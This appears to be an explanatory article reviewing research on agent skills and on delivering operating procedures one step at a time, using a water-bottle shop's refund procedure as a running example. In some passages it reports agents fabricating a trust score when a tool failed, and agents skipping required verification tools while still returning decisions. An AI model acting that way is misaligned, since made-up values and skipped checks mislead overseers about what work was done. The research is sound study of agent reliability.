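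The O'Reilly article reports that an engineer objected to an earlier edition of this test because teams write skills after doing the work, when they know what went wrong, rather than before. The objection also applies to the current edition. The results are evidence against asking an agent to write instructions for a job it hasn't done, but they don't show how well it could write them after doing the job.

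### A higher pass rate can mean less predictable results

Nothing so far shows that a skill makes an agent more predictable, because a pass rate counts only how often the result was right. It can rise while the results become harder to predict. Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p, independently on each run. The chance that two runs end the same way, both passing or both failing, is

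p² + (1 − p)²

Pass rates on the flood task were close to 2 percent without the skill and 68.5 percent with it. An agent that passes 2 percent of the time gets the same result on two runs 96 percent of the time, because it nearly always fails. At 68.5 percent, two runs agree 57 percent of the time. The skill would make such an agent far more useful, but its manager would be far less sure of the result of any one run. The actual rates pool 18 pairings, some of which may pass every time, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than measure it.

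The formula also doesn't account for the steps the agent took in each run. Li and colleagues ran each task three times and released the records, so others could measure path consistency from them, but the benchmark's own tables report averages.

### Is it the skill or just more text?

A second gap is that the cause of the gain is unclear. An agent with a skill receives more text than an agent without one, and extra text of any kind might change what a model does. Giving some agents irrelevant text of the same length would test this, but Li and colleagues didn't do so and list it as future work. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of a skill for writing code, argues that such experiments should include this placebo by default.

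*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) did include a placebo. Huang had a model write one skill for each of four kinds of data work, then pasted the relevant skill into the prompt for 56 tasks. The placebo was a skill of almost identical length about setting up office supplies. Models passed 68.3 percent of tasks with no skill, 67.5 percent with the relevant skill and 66.9 percent with the placebo. The differences are too small to count as effects.

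This makes it less likely that length alone produced SkillsBench's gain, since irrelevant text brought no gain here. But it doesn't rule that out, because Huang's models answered in a single shot, without tools to act on what they read. The trial also included no expert-written skill, so we can't know whether a good one would have helped on these tasks.

*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) takes a different approach, changing one part of a skill at a time. Renaming or rewording a skill mostly preserved its effect, but putting a different procedure under the old name eliminated the largest gains. The flood skill also suggests that content matters, since office-supply advice is unlikely to teach an agent hydrology. The gain in SkillsBench therefore probably comes mostly from what the skills contain, though it is still unknown how many of the 16.6 points would remain if the skills were compared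 with a placebo.

### What repeated runs have shown so far

To measure predictability, a study would have to run an agent on the same task many times with a skill and many times without, then compare how much its behaviour varies. Several later studies come close. *ORAgentBench* (2026) repeats its operations-research tasks three times, but only without skills. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) runs SkillsBench tasks at least sixteen times each with the original skill and with a version that a model had rewritten over thirty rounds. Agents solved 75.3 percent of tasks at least once with the original and 63.2 percent with the rewrite. The share of tasks solved at least once is a poor measure of reliability, though it does show that the drop wasn't just bad luck on a single run.

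*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) does measure stability, over five runs per task, and compares skills that different agents wrote for themselves. It suggests that some skills produce steadier results because they contain more executable details, which leave the agent fewer choices on each run. A general skill can supply sound knowledge and still leave many choices to the agent. For example, "identify the customer" leaves more choices than "ask for the email address on the order". Because the paper compares these skills only with each other, it can't show whether having a skill is better than having none.

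In Huang's results, three runs all passed or all failed in 93.4 percent of combinations of task, model and condition. This is limited evidence of consistency, because the figure pools runs with and without skills and covers outcomes on short tasks where models had few chances to diverge.

Lee and colleagues have planned a more direct test, with 20,400 runs on newer models than SkillsBench used, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of it examines whether agents open the right skill when given identical inputs repeatedly. One part compares agents with and without a skill, counting how often they do something the user didn't ask for, such as running the project's tests after changing its code. This would show whether having a skill changes this one habit, but not whether the agent's whole sequence of steps becomes more regular.

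Scripts were more consistent than models in *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026). Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, had models turn questions into database queries, running each of 42 tasks three times. Depending on the model, the answers disagreed on 38 to 74 percent of the tasks. Weber and Taneja then replaced the repeated reasoning with scripts, which gave the same output in all 456 repetitions.

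The scripts needed a check to decide which requests they could handle. It wrongly accepted 2.6 percent of naturally reworded requests and 26 percent of those near the edge of a script's range. A script that receives the wrong kind of request gives the same wrong answer every time.

Most skills mix the two. In the shop's return skill, refund_sum.py computes the same amount for the same order every time, even if its formula is wrong. The other four steps are prose, so the model has to interpret "gift" and "a yes" again in each conversation. It can also calculate the refund itself instead of running the script.

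## Skills on tasks they were not written for

In SkillsBench, every task came with skills that suited it. A company with a large skill library can't count on that. The right skill may be hard to find among thousands, nobody may have written it yet, or the website it describes may have changed. The agent then has to work from the nearest match, which may be worse than no skill at all. Even in SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks.

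### Finding a skill among 34,000

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object that SkillsBench's skills nearly give away the solutions. For example, the three skills for the flood task name the data service to call, give the web address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting flood days. To see what happens without such help, the researchers collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and reran 84 of the tasks under conditions increasingly close to ordinary use. Three models attempted each task three times per condition.

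| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 (% passed) | Kimi K2.5 (% passed) | Qwen3.5 (% passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent must load the task's own skills | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Agent may load them or not | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent must search a collection that includes them | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent must search a collection without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

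Claude's pass rate was four points lower when it could choose which skills to load than when it had to load them all. Given the choice, it loaded all of a task's own skills in 49 percent of runs. When the researchers mixed in distracting skills, that share fell to 31 percent and its pass rate fell to 43.5 percent. Kimi opened skills more often than Claude but did no better when it had to load them all, so opening a skill evidently isn't enough if the agent can't use it well.

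Having to search for skills caused a further loss. The best search method, which let the agent write its own queries, inspect the results and try again, put only 65.5 percent of the right skills among the top five results. A single search on the task description found 47 percent.

Without the purpose-written skills, Claude opened a skill in 16 percent of runs and scored only 3 points higher than with no skills, down from 15.8 points higher. Kimi and Qwen fell below their no-skill scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, which is plausible, but Kimi's deficit amounts to only five of 252 runs and Qwen's to two. The study gives much better evidence that the benefit of skills nearly disappears than that irrelevant skills do harm.

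### Rewriting a skill for the task

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy called query-specific refinement. The agent reads the task and the skills it has found, attempts a solution, and judges that attempt without access to the official test. It then writes a new set of skills from whatever seemed useful and uses them for the real attempt.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks that has no purpose-written skills. Claude passed 57.7 percent of the tasks without skills, 61.4 percent with skills it had found, and 65.5 percent with refined ones. Refinement accounts for 4.1 of the 7.8 points Claude gained, and it added 5.6 points for Kimi and 4.9 for Qwen. In one task, about splitting a neural network across processors, Claude found two partly relevant skills but used only one, and its program failed. After refinement, it combined the two and passed every test.

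On SkillsBench, refinement raised Claude's score from 40.1 to 48.2 percent when the collection included the right skills. Without them, the score fell slightly, from 38.4 to 37.9 percent. Liu and colleagues infer that refinement amplifies what the skills already contain but can't supply missing knowledge. Refinement can also lower scores if the agent misjudges which skills helped, which may be why Kimi's score fell from 33.5 to 26.7 percent even with the right skills in the collection.

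Some of the gain on Terminal-Bench may come from practice, since the refining agent had already attempted the task once and the agent without skills hadn't. A fairer comparison would give the agent without skills a first attempt too. Refinement also makes auditing harder, because the agent follows a text written minutes earlier that nobody who approved the library has read.

### Skills that models write from experience

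Models can also fill gaps in a library by writing skills from records of past work. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested this in five areas: household tasks in a simulated home (the benchmark ALFWorld), spreadsheets, software repair, web search and tool calling. Six models each attempted half the tasks in an area. Five models then each wrote a skill from each set of records, and the model that had produced the records attempted the other half of the tasks with each skill in turn in its prompt. The test tasks were new to the agent but of the same kind as those it had already attempted.

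This gave 150 combinations of writer, user and area. In 37 of them, about a quarter, the skill lowered the user's score. Losses were most common in ALFWorld, at 14 of 30 combinations, compared with four of 30 each for spreadsheets and software repair.

Most of these losses were small. The largest was 5.7 points, in web search, and none in ALFWorld exceeded 3.5. The largest gain was 14.7 points. Each figure averages three evaluations, so some of the smaller losses are probably due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the differences between the models using the skills in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4 improved with all five writers' skills and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, did worse with those from four of the five.

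The best performers didn't write the best skills. GPT-5.4 scored highest on spreadsheets without any skill, but the skills it wrote added only 1.7 points on average, compared with 5.9 for those written by the much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Good skills were also hard to recognise by reading them. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would lead to better performance. It chose correctly in 46.4 percent of 151 pairs, and in only 15.8 percent of those where the results differed by at least five points. In a spreadsheet pair they examined closely, the better skill listed specific failures and remedies, while the worse one gave sensible general advice. When they told GPT-5.4 to look for concrete failures, specific actions and warnings against risky actions, its accuracy rose to 73.8 percent. They derived these criteria from pairs in the same experiment, so the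 improvement may be smaller on new skills.

### Learned skills on altered tasks

An agent can also meet the kind of task it learned from in slightly different surroundings. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, altered tasks in ways that left the correct answer and the scoring unchanged. They added irrelevant text to some requests and distracting material to some of the files an agent had to search. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash worked on spreadsheets with and without skills that it had learned from unaltered tasks, using a method called ACE that builds up a playbook of rules:

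| Agent | Unaltered tasks (%) | Extra text in the request (%) | Extra material in the workbook (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without skills | 79.58 | 83.75 | 82.50 |
| With learned skills | 90.00 | 77.50 | 78.75 |

The learned skills added more than ten points on unaltered tasks, but on altered tasks the agent scored 6.25 and 3.75 points lower with them than without them.

With 80 test tasks, those deficits amount to five tasks and three tasks. The agent without skills also scored higher on the altered tasks than on the unaltered ones. Clutter shouldn't help, so the scores probably vary by a few points by chance. The reversal comes from one learning method, one model and one benchmark. Across six benchmarks, three methods and two models, agents with learned skills usually scored higher on altered tasks than agents without skills did on unaltered ones. The reversal is therefore better seen as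 a possible result than as the normal one.

From individual cases, Yu and colleagues find that a learned skill can go wrong by keeping an assumption but losing the condition that made it true, which might be called a frozen premise. In one of their spreadsheet cases, an agent misread rows that already contained data and overwrote the formula for the total, turning a pass into a failure. Unlike the agent in the table, this one had learned from altered tasks, but the danger is the same. An instruction to fill in certain rows is safe only if it also includes a way to recognise rows that the agent should leave alone.

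A skill written for the water-bottle shop could easily depend on a circumstance that later changes. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty batch, and for a week its staff refund leaking bottles without asking for them back. A model that writes a skill from that week's records might include "refund leaking bottles without a return" and leave out the recall. The agent would then keep refunding bottles this way long after the recall ended.

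In *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, one generated skill dropped the jurisdiction and case status to which its rules applied, and another dropped a condition about which branch of a clinical procedure a patient was on. The paper suggests that each rule should state what evidence triggers it, which outputs it changes and when it stops applying. A reviewer could check for all three before approving a skill.

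More learning doesn't necessarily correct such errors. When Yu and colleagues let the spreadsheet agent learn from tasks with the same alterations as the test, its scores fell further, to 71.25 and 70 percent. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) followed one skill through repeated revisions and tested it on 40 spreadsheet tasks whose workbooks had an unfamiliar structure. Between the fourth and eighth rounds of revision, results got worse on 13 tasks, improved on five and stayed the same on 22.

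Changes to a website can do more damage than clutter. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tested four ways of learning skills for web agents and pooled the results. Success fell from 41 percent in the base condition to 35 percent when the changes affected what the agent perceived, and to 19 percent when they affected which actions still worked. Across the same three conditions, the share of skills that failed when called rose from 10 to 17 to 28 percent. The changes may have made the tasks harder for any agent, so the fall in success can't all be attributed to the skills.

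### More regular, but no more capable

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether learned skills make an agent's steps more regular, which none of the studies above did. It used a method called BiPA to analyse the logs of agents' runs. It studied three skill optimizers, which are programs that repeatedly rewrite a skill and keep the changes that raise success on a small set of practice tasks. Two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, attempted test tasks in command-line work, customer service and business processes.

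All the optimizers started from the same seed, a general skill from a public repository. The seed's instruction is to make a fresh and complete check before claiming to have finished. The sixteen skills that the optimizers derived from it had an average success rate only 0.1 points above the seed's.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how many tasks each agent could solve at least once in three runs:

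| Comparison | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Seed compared with no skill | 36 | 13 |
| Learned skills compared with the seed, all three optimizers together | 57 | 62 |

The hand-written seed clearly extended the range of tasks the agents could solve. With the learned skills, the agents could solve some new tasks but lost the ability to solve about as many others.

The learned skills did make some behaviour more regular. Sequences of tool calls were more similar across the three runs than they had been with the seed in 68 percent of tasks whose success rate rose, and in 49 percent of tasks whose success rate didn't change. Zhou and colleagues conclude that learned skills "sharpen the agent's behavior; they do not expand it."

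This is more direct evidence about path consistency than SkillsBench provides, but it has two weaknesses. It compares one skill with another, not with an agent given only a goal. And if there are fewer ways to succeed at a task than to fail, runs will become more alike whenever the success rate rises, whatever the cause.

The learned skills also made the agents read about 16 percent more input tokens than the seed did. For the skills learned with DeepSeek, extra turns accounted for about 73 percent of the increase and the longer skill text for about 21 percent. These skills gained 37 rules on average, and about half of the added rules that the researchers classified told the agent to check its work. Checking takes extra turns, and on each turn the harness sends the model the whole conversation again. If the fixed instructions take up F tokens and the conversation grows by h tokens per turn,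 an agent that takes R turns reads

R × F + h × R × (R − 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 10,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 more per turn, 20 turns cost 390,000 tokens and 22 turns cost 451,000. In this invented case, ten percent more turns cost 16 percent more tokens. Zhou and colleagues measured increases of 14 to 16 percent for ten percent more turns.

Some of the extra turns may be useful. In the business tasks, DeepSeek often changed several records in a single turn with the seed, but almost always changed one at a time with the learned skills. Changing one record at a time prevents two changes from overwriting each other and probably makes the log easier to follow.

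The optimizers had reported much better results. With DeepSeek, two of them reported gains of 3 to 17 points on the practice tasks. But an optimizer that tries several versions on at most 30 tasks and keeps the highest scorer will usually report a gain even if every version is equally good. Zhou and colleagues simulated this selection with versions identical to the seed, and the simulated gains matched the reported ones 56 to 94 percent of the time.

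The learned skills also transferred poorly. In nine tests with a different model or benchmark, only one skill beat the seed, by 1.9 points, and most of the extra cost remained.

### Where skills did carry over

The seed skill was also used on tasks it wasn't written for, and it raised average success in five of the six model-benchmark combinations. The advice "Check before you say you're done" presumably works across different tasks because it depends on so little about each one.

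Robot skills can also be useful beyond their original task. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents controlled a simulated robot arm by writing code, then saved what they learned as text and reusable programs. One such program finds a table's height by lowering the arm until it touches something. The researchers then gave agents a single skill learned on a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rate rose from 30 to 44 percent, and its average time fell from 86 to 66 minutes. Opus 5's success rate slipped from 60 to 56 percent, but its average time fell from 77 to 43.5 minutes. A skill from another task can evidently save an agent a lot of exploration without making it more likely to succeed.

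Skills transferred more strongly between agents. Without skills, Kimi K3 eventually completed 48 percent of its robot tasks. With skills from one of four other agents, it completed 80 to 94 percent, depending on the agent. The other agents had learned these skills on the same tasks, so the result shows that a weaker agent can use a stronger one's experience, but not that it can apply that experience to new tasks.

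These results look better than those of Zhou and colleagues, perhaps because the skills differed in content. A working program for measuring a table saves the next agent trial and error, while another reminder to check the result adds little to a seed that already requires checking.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, suggest that a skill that suits a strong agent may not suit a weak one because the strong agent fills in steps the skill leaves out, such as inspecting a file before editing it, while the weak agent omits them. Their method compares the two agents' records of the same task, labelling each step by its role (preparation, execution, checking, recovery, output or other). If the weak agent leaves out a check, for example, a model adds it to the skill as a required step, with a condition for when it counts as complete.

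Lan and colleagues report that the adapted skills raised weak agents' pass rates on three benchmarks. The skills also helped the strong agent and transferred to an unseen task with a related structure. The strong agent's improvement suggests that even capable models don't always fill in what a skill omits.

Researchers hoped to reuse procedures in this way before the SKILL.md format existed. Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 method by Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues, extracted recurring routines from an agent's past runs for reuse. Wang and colleagues called these routines workflows, but they were advisory procedures because they were text for a model to read. The method was one of the four in *SkillShift-Bench* and, like the others, succeeded less often when the websites changed.

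### How often a skill has to fit

A skill can help on some tasks and hurt on others, so someone deciding whether to install it needs to weigh the two. *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by running an agent on the same tasks with and without a candidate skill. It counts repairs, where the skill turns a failure into a success, and regressions, where it does the opposite, then keeps the candidate whose repairs most exceed its regressions. On held-out tasks, the chosen skills raised the average accuracy of eight models by 3.3 to 10.1 points.

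A similar calculation shows how often a skill has to fit. Suppose it adds g points to the success rate on tasks it fits and costs l points on tasks it doesn't. If it fits a share s of all tasks, the average change is

s × g − (1 − s) × l

which is positive when

s > l / (g + l)

Suppose a skill adds 17 points on tasks it fits and loses 7 on the rest. It raises the average score if it fits more than 7/24 of the tasks, or about 29 percent. The 17 is close to the average gain in SkillsBench and the 7 to its largest loss on a single task, so neither number describes an ordinary library. In the spreadsheet experiment by Yu and colleagues, one agent's learned skills added 10.4 points on unaltered tasks and lowered scores by 6.25 when requests contained extra text, which puts the threshold at 37.5 percent. With the smaller loss of 3.75 points, it would be about 26 percent. The same formula gives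 the Playbook operator's threshold of six fitting cases in ten.

The formula assumes that the agent uses the skill every time, but an agent that can tell when a skill fits will do better. If it opened the skill on 60 percent of the fitting tasks and only 20 percent of the others, the threshold in the illustration would drop from 29 to about 12 percent. The formula also leaves out the work of writing and maintaining the skill and any extra tokens it uses, and it assumes that a skill either fits a task or doesn't. An average can hide losses on individual tasks, too. The learned skills in the BiPA study barely changed overall success, but the 62 lost tasks would have mattered to users who relied on them.

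Its most serious flaw is that it counts every success and failure equally. Suppose each extra success on a refund saves the shop $10 in staff time, while each extra failure sends $200 to the wrong person. With the same 17-point gain and 7-point loss, the skill would save an average of $1.70 on each request it fits and lose an average of $14 on each one it doesn't. It would have to fit 89 percent of requests to break even.

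A skill's author can reduce that loss by telling the agent when to stop. The shop's return skill tells it to stop if an order isn't marked "delivered". If the agent obeys, the only loss is the time it takes to hand the customer to a person.

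## Operating procedures delivered one step at a time

An instruction to stop protects the water-bottle shop only if the agent reaches it before paying the customer. Enforcing the order of the steps should make that more likely. Schabert and Peters measured how much difference enforcement makes in 15,475 runs, recording the agents' routes as well as their answers. Every agent had a procedure, so the experiment compares advisory procedures with enforced ones and can't show how the agents would have done with only a goal.

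### SOP-Bench

The tasks come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 2,000 cases built by a team nearly all at Amazon. Its domains include registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and checking a company's credentials ("know your business"). Each domain has one procedure and its own tools. The agent gets these and the facts of a case, and returns a decision, which a program compares with the correct one.

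Experts drafted the procedures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refined them and generated the cases and the tool code, and experts checked the results. The mock tools look up stored answers instead of contacting a real insurer or warehouse. This makes the runs repeatable but removes the timeouts and format changes that an agent would face at work.

Nandi and colleagues deliberately made some domains messy. The video annotation domain has 26 tools, but a task needs only six. When they removed the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8 to 37 percent. Difficulty also varies between domains. The best pairing of model and agent design got every patient-registration case right, while the best pairing for know-your-business got 58 percent right.

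It is unclear how closely the procedures resemble real ones. In the first edition of *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) warned that the procedures were generated by language models and didn't represent any real organisation's practice. The 2026 edition describes them as the work of human experts who drew on real industrial procedures. Yet the ten procedures that appear in both have the same lengths, tools and numbers of cases in each.

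The first edition has a good example of what can go wrong with an advisory procedure. In a content-moderation task, the agent had to call a tool that calculates how far to trust a user. When the tool failed, the agent sometimes made up a score between 0 and 100 and carried on.

### The same text, whole or in steps

Schabert and Peters first rewrote the procedures using the keywords of RFC 2119, an internet-standards document that defines MUST, SHOULD and MAY. They also specified the tool for each step, its parameters, the thresholds for each decision and how to handle unusual cases. In early trials, the keywords alone had made almost no difference.

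In one condition, the agent received the whole rewritten procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server delivered it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Applied to the shop's returns, step delivery would go like this:

1. The agent calls a tool named run_sop, and the server replies with the first step, "Identify the customer."
2. The agent looks her up and sends back a structured record of what it did and found.
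3. The server releases the next step, "Fetch the order."
4. This continues until the last step, after which the agent gives its answer.

The server sends the next step only after the agent reports on the current one, so the agent can't read ahead. The report doesn't prove that the agent did the work. The agent still has to decide which branch of a step applies, whereas in *Beyond IVR* (2026), a customer support benchmark, software outside the model picks the branch too.

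The experiment used four open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, GLM 5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B. Each model attempted every case once in each condition, across 13 domains. The adherence results cover 12 of these domains and exclude video annotation, which has too many branches for the measure to work.

### When a run counts as following the procedure

For each case, Schabert and Peters drew up a set of expected tools and calculated

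coverage = expected tools the agent called / all expected tools

A run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least one half. Adherence is the share of all runs that pass this test.

The test is lenient. Suppose a refund requires four tools: one each to find the customer, fetch the order, calculate the amount and pay. An agent that only finds the customer and pays has a coverage of 2/4 and counts as adherent, though it never checked whether the bottle had arrived. It would also count if it paid before finding her, because the sequence of calls doesn't affect the score. Neither does passing the right parameters or using what the tools returned. Schabert and Peters chose a low threshold so as not to penalise runs that properly ended early or took a shorter branch.

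Path consistency applies only to adherent runs:

path consistency = adherent runs with the most common sequence of tool calls / all adherent runs

They calculated this for each domain and averaged the results.

Grounded success requires a correct answer as well as adherence:

grounded success = correct adherent runs / all runs

A correct answer from a run that fails the adherence test is ungrounded. Since every correct answer is one or the other,

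raw success = grounded success + ungrounded success

Ministral shows why the distinction matters. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it had 61.0 percent grounded and 4.5 percent ungrounded success, for a raw success rate of 65.5 percent. With steps, it had 67.5 and 0.3 percent, for a raw rate of 67.8. The changes add up in the same way:

+6.5 − 4.2 = +2.3 points

Grounded success rose by 6.5 points, but the number of correct answers barely changed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in correct answers runs from −0.7 to 5.4 points, so there may have been no gain. The improvement offers little to a manager who cares only about correct decisions, but a good deal to one who must show that somebody checked each customer.

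### Adherence improved more than consistency

Step delivery raised adherence for every model. Its effect on path consistency was smaller and less certain:

| Model | Adherence, whole text (%) | Adherence, steps (%) | Consistency, whole text (%) | Consistency, steps (%) | Change in consistency, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 | 95 | 53 | 58 | +4.6 (−1.8 to 11.3) |
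| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 97 | 65 | 78 | +13.7 (5.8 to 23.0) |
| GLM 5 | 92 | 99 | 70 | 77 | +7.0 (0.1 to 17.9) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 | 99 | 74 | 79 | +4.5 (−0.3 to 10.0) |

DeepSeek clearly became more consistent, while GLM's gain is only just distinguishable from zero. Ministral and Kimi may not have become more consistent.

Consistency depends a lot on how much the procedure branches. On procedures that run straight from start to finish, the three larger models reached 97 to 100 percent consistency when given one step at a time. GLM, for instance, went from six different sequences of tool calls for classifying dangerous goods to one. On customer service and email sorting, which have many branches, consistency stayed between 21 and 37 percent. A supervisor therefore can't predict consistency on either kind of procedure from the average across both.

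Delivering a procedure one step at a time didn't always reduce the number of distinct tool-call sequences, even for a strong model on a simple procedure. Kimi used one sequence to classify dangerous goods when given the whole text, but four when given steps. Across the 12 domains, Ministral's number of distinct sequences rose by 47 percent. It also had about a quarter more adherent runs, which left room for more sequences, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Schabert and Peters found that Ministral called the tools in different orders, especially on branching procedures, so although it was much more likely to do the prescribed work, it wasn't clearly more likely to do it in the same order.

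### Right answers without the checks

Know-your-business had the most ungrounded answers. It is the vetting task on which 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers bypassed the advisory procedure, and its 90 cases per model are worth counting out:

| Model | Correct, whole text | Of these, ungrounded | Correct, steps | Of these, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
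| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Delivering the procedure one step at a time nearly eliminated ungrounded answers, but it also eliminated many correct ones. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35. Its grounded answers went from 37 to 35, so making it do the checks didn't turn its shortcuts into properly supported answers. Kimi's grounded answers rose from 37 to 54, but it too had fewer correct answers overall.

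Schabert and Peters describe the ungrounded answers as coming from runs that called none of the verification tools. But a run fails their measure if it calls fewer than half of the expected tools, so some of these runs may have called some of them.

One excluded domain shows how an agent can do well by avoiding its tools. In a warehouse-inspection task, the agent had to call a tool to check whether a barcode matched. Because of a bug, the tool based its answer on whether the order number was even, which contradicted the official answer in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that always believed the tool could score at most 58.7 percent. DeepSeek scored 57 percent when given the whole text and 45 percent when given one step at a time. With the whole text, it skipped the tool and read the barcode result from a column in the case data.

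The version that ignored the procedure was more accurate, and in this case it was right to ignore the faulty tool. But the same habit would be dangerous where the tool works and the data supplied with the request is out of date. Schabert and Peters found the bug because the step records showed the agent doing everything correctly in cases that the benchmark marked wrong.

### Small losses for strong models

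The larger models gave fewer correct answers with steps:

| Model | Grounded, whole text (%) | Grounded, steps (%) | Change in grounded, points (95% interval) | Change in raw, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 61.0 | 67.5 | +6.5 (3.4 to 9.6) | +2.3 (−0.7 to 5.4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6 | 79.0 | +0.4 (−2.2 to 3.0) | −2.5 (−5.1 to −0.1) |
| GLM 5 | 84.8 | 82.0 | −2.9 (−5.2 to −0.5) | −4.7 (−6.9 to −2.4) |
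| Kimi K2.5 | 85.5 | 83.8 | −1.7 (−4.0 to 0.7) | −3.8 (−6.0 to −1.5) |

GLM's grounded result depends on how one averages. It lost 2.9 points when every run counted equally and gained 0.8 when every domain did.

Rewriting the procedures made a much larger difference than delivering them in steps. In a separate comparison, Schabert and Peters gave DeepSeek the original text, the original with added tool descriptions, and the rewritten text in both forms:

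| What DeepSeek received | Raw success (%) | Grounded success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| Original with tool descriptions | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| Rewritten procedure, whole | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Rewritten procedure, in steps | 78.0 | 77.8 |

An organisation with vague procedures would therefore do well to rewrite them before it builds a server. But the rewriting also created most of DeepSeek's shortcuts, which step-by-step delivery prevents. Ungrounded answers rose from 0.3 percent of its correct answers with the original text to 5.1 percent with the rewritten text, apparently because the clearer text let the model work out a decision without calling the tools.

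Step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per run and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because each step adds a turn in which the model rereads the conversation. A Kimi run went from 2.1 to 4.4 cents and from 37 to 81 seconds. Schabert and Peters didn't use prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed and would have reduced the extra cost.

Ministral with steps costs about 1.5 cents per grounded answer, about 3.5 times less than Kimi with steps. Kimi with the whole text is a fairer comparison, at about 2.5 cents per grounded answer and a grounded success rate of 85.5 percent, compared with Ministral's 67.5 percent. For a strong model, paying more for steps improves adherence and records but doesn't produce more grounded answers.

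### Why steps help, and what the agent can't see

In every run, an agent with a whole procedure in its prompt has to work out where it is in the text, which step comes next, which tool that step needs and how the result affects the later steps. Step delivery gives it one short instruction at a time. Schabert and Peters argue that Ministral couldn't work these things out from the full procedure, and the results by domain support them. The largest gains came where agents had been abandoning the procedure. On a fraud-detection task about spoofed traffic, Ministral's grounded success rose from 6 to 64 percent and DeepSeek's from 9 to 68 percent.

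The largest losses came in domains with many branches. Averaged over the four models, grounded success fell by 21.6 points on video classification. Two procedures for detecting abuse of a referral scheme also showed losses: 14.0 points on the harder one, which has six tools and seven possible outcomes, and 6.4 points on the easier one, which has three of each. This difference suggests that branching itself causes the losses, although some domains had as few as 30 cases and Schabert and Peters give no intervals for individual domains.

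A shop could easily write a procedure that fails when delivered one step at a time. Suppose step four of its complaints procedure reads "If the customer is still unhappy, pass her to a manager", and step six reads "If she is unhappy only about the delivery time, offer a voucher and close the case." If a customer is still unhappy only about the delivery time, an agent that has read both steps can tell that step six is more specific, but an agent that has received only step four will call the manager.

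Grounded success is adherence multiplied by accuracy among adherent runs. When Ministral received the whole text, adherence was 75.9 percent and accuracy among adherent runs was 80.4 percent, so grounded success was 61.0 percent. When it received one step at a time, adherence rose to 94.7 percent, but accuracy among adherent runs fell to 71.2 percent. Schabert and Peters call this accuracy "roughly unchanged" in their main text, but their appendix gives a drop of 9.1 points. Accuracy among adherent runs also fell for the other three models, by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

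They attribute the drop to hard cases that an agent would once have abandoned, which now enter the adherent group and lower its average. That is probably part of the reason, but adding runs to the adherent group can't reduce the number of correct adherent runs, so it can't explain GLM's loss of 2.9 points in grounded success. When given one step at a time, GLM must have got some cases wrong that it had got right with the whole text.

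### Hiding the rest may not be necessary

Delivering a procedure one step at a time changes several things together. The agent sees less text at once, can't skip ahead, and receives extra advice with each step, such as to treat an empty reply from a tool as a success. Schabert and Peters didn't test these changes separately. They suggest an experiment in which the agent sees one step at a time but can ask for any other step.

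*Compile, Then Page* comes close to such a test. Its method turns a procedure into a program of small routines. Conventional software tracks the current position in the program and shows the model only the active routine. The model talks to the customer, calls tools and judges the evidence. In a control condition, the model saw the whole program with the active part marked. For strong models, the marker alone produced most of the improvement in correctly refusing requests, and hiding the rest of the program added a smaller amount.

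This suggests that a strong agent mostly needs to know where it is in the procedure. If so, a shop could show it the whole return procedure with the current step highlighted and keep most of the benefit without hiding the other steps. The control measured refusals, though, and an agent that can see the whole text may still be able to take the shortcuts that delivering one step at a time prevented.

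### Finding a faulty step

An agent that receives a procedure one step at a time can't correct an error in it, because it has nothing to compare the wrong step with. The step records are useful in that case because they show where the run went wrong.

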